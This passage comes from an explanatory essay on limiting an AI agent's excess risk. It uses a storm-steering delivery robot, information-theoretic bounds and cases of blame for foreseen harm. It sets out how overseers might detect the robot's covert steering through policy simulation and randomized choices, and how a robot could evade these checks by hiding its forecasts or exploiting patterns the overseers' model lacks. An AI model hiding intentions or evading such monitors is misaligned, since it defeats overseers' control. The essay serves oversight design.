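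ΔH(with information) ≤ ΔH(without information) + I

Here ΔH is the largest reduction in the system's entropy that a controller can achieve, and I is the number of bits it has learned about the system's state. Each bit therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one more bit.

If a controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone, acting blindly achieves nothing, because the switch remains as likely to be on as off. Once the controller learns the switch's position, which is one bit of information, it can make sure the switch ends up off. Other actions need no information, such as a machine pushing every switch to "off" regardless of where each one started. Bursting a dam works the same way, because the valley floods whatever the weather. But the robot has to know something about the air to cause a particular storm by slightly altering its crossing.

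Chaos makes such knowledge hard to maintain. In the doubling model, uncertainty about x grows by one bit every 1.5 days, so a controller must learn at least one bit every 1.5 days just to keep x within a fixed range. Touchette and Lloyd write that without information about the system's position, a controller "merely acts as a perturbation to the system".

A related inequality gives the least information the robot needs for the thousand ways of crossing. If its choice raises the risk of a storm from p0 to p1, the choice must carry at least

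p1 · log₂(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) · log₂[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

bits of information about which ways lead to a storm.

| Risk of a storm after the robot's choice | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 1% (blind choice) | 0 bits |
| 2% | 0.006 bits |
| 10% | 0.2 bits |
| 50% | 2.3 bits |
| 99.996% | 6.6 bits |

Beyond the predictability horizon the robot has practically no such information, so no single choice can noticeably change the odds. Park is right to this extent. But near the horizon an overseer should not dismiss a forecast merely because it is poor, since less than a hundredth of a bit of information could be enough to double a small risk. These figures are also minimums, because a robot that knew exactly which gust would start a storm would still need a way to produce it.

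### Foresight and blame

People, too, become responsible for more when they can foresee more. The roulette croupier's pause was innocent because it favoured no number. But suppose he has learned to predict where the ball will land, and pauses only when this helps a friend. The casino will dismiss him, although each pause looks the same as before. The number 17 still comes up about once in 37 spins over all pauses by all croupiers, but far more often when he pauses and his friend has bet on it.

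Someone can also foresee a harm without aiming at it. Suppose a pilot knows from a perfect forecast that if she passes north of a certain cloud, a tornado will strike a village a week later, and that if she passes south, nothing bad will happen. Both routes take equally long. Most people would blame her for flying north out of indifference, but not a colleague who took the same route without the forecast. Yet if she always ignores such forecasts, her flights do not make tornadoes more frequent. Her policy has zero excess risk, so a specification meant to cover indifference needs another rule. It could require the agent, when several options serve the task equally well, to avoid any that it expects to do more harm than another.

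A stricter rule that forbids every option with a foreseeable victim would paralyze the agent again. In the city with about 100 accidental deaths a year, a robot with perfect foresight could name about 100 people who would die only if it crossed now and about 100 others who would die only if it waited. Under the milder rule, it would compare the total deaths from each option. These totals vary by chance, and the best of 1,000 independent moments to cross would typically lead to about 70 deaths that year instead of 100. Since the robot could save about 30 lives by timing its crossing, choosing a moment at random would no longer seem innocent.

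Governments that learned to steer hurricanes would face a similar problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions could create winners and losers in different countries, and that this raises questions of liability and consent. If a government diverts a hurricane from a large city to a thinly populated coast, fewer people may die, but everyone on that coast is in greater danger. The clause's cap on the risk to each person could forbid the diversion even if it reduces total deaths. If the government leaves the hurricane alone, it complies with the clause, because the baseline is a world without steering, but the people in the city may well think the government has harmed them.

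### Whose information should count?

A designer who sets a limit on excess risk has to specify whether to judge that risk by what the agent knows, what its overseers know, or the best information anyone could obtain.

A standard based on the agent's information catches the storm-seeking robot immediately, because the robot chooses a crossing that, by its own forecasts, will almost certainly cause a storm. However, overseers would have to find out what the robot knows, and a robot hiding its intentions could also hide its forecasts. The standard also rewards ignorance, as Unruh's test does when it uses only the agent's beliefs. As the agent's foresight improves, a limit on the risk to each person approaches the rule against foreseeable victims.

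Overseers can calculate probabilities from their own information without inspecting the robot's internal reasoning. If they look at each crossing separately, they find a risk of 1 per cent and miss the steering. They can catch it by simulating the whole policy, including the robot's forecasting system. In Miyoshi and Sun's design, the robot can't see the simulated world directly. It receives only realistic measurements, makes its own forecasts and acts on them. Over repeated runs, a robot that seeks storms will produce too many. But the test works only if the robot can forecast the simulated weather about as well as the real weather. If it has learned to exploit patterns in the real atmosphere that the overseers' world model leaves out, its forecasts will fail in the simulation, and the overseers will find a risk of only 1 per cent.

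Judging an agent by the best available information gives it no reason to stay ignorant, and the result doesn't depend on how much its overseers know. This is also the most demanding standard. A delivery robot that had to consult a global forecast ensemble before every crossing would make few deliveries, and an action that is acceptable this year could become a violation next year because of a better model. Designers can make the standard less demanding by requiring only the effort that is reasonable for the danger, as the excess-risk clause does. An operator that steers hurricanes would then need the best forecasts in the world, while one that delivers parcels would need good sensors and records of local accidents.

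Overseers' information is the most practical basis for the probabilities, provided they treat everything the agent knows as part of the policy they evaluate. This approach is less reliable when the agent has a better model than they do. Overseers can partly address this by taking some choices away from the agent. If 1,000 moments to cross are equally good for the delivery, a random number generator that the robot cannot predict can pick one. The choice then carries no information about the weather, so by Touchette and Lloyd's bound the robot cannot use it to steer. A casino can do the same by letting a machine time the spin. Randomization does not work for choices that matter to the task, such as which route to take or whether to go at all, and a robot that can also choose its speed could use that to correct an unwelcome starting time. For those choices, overseers still have to measure the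 excess risk.
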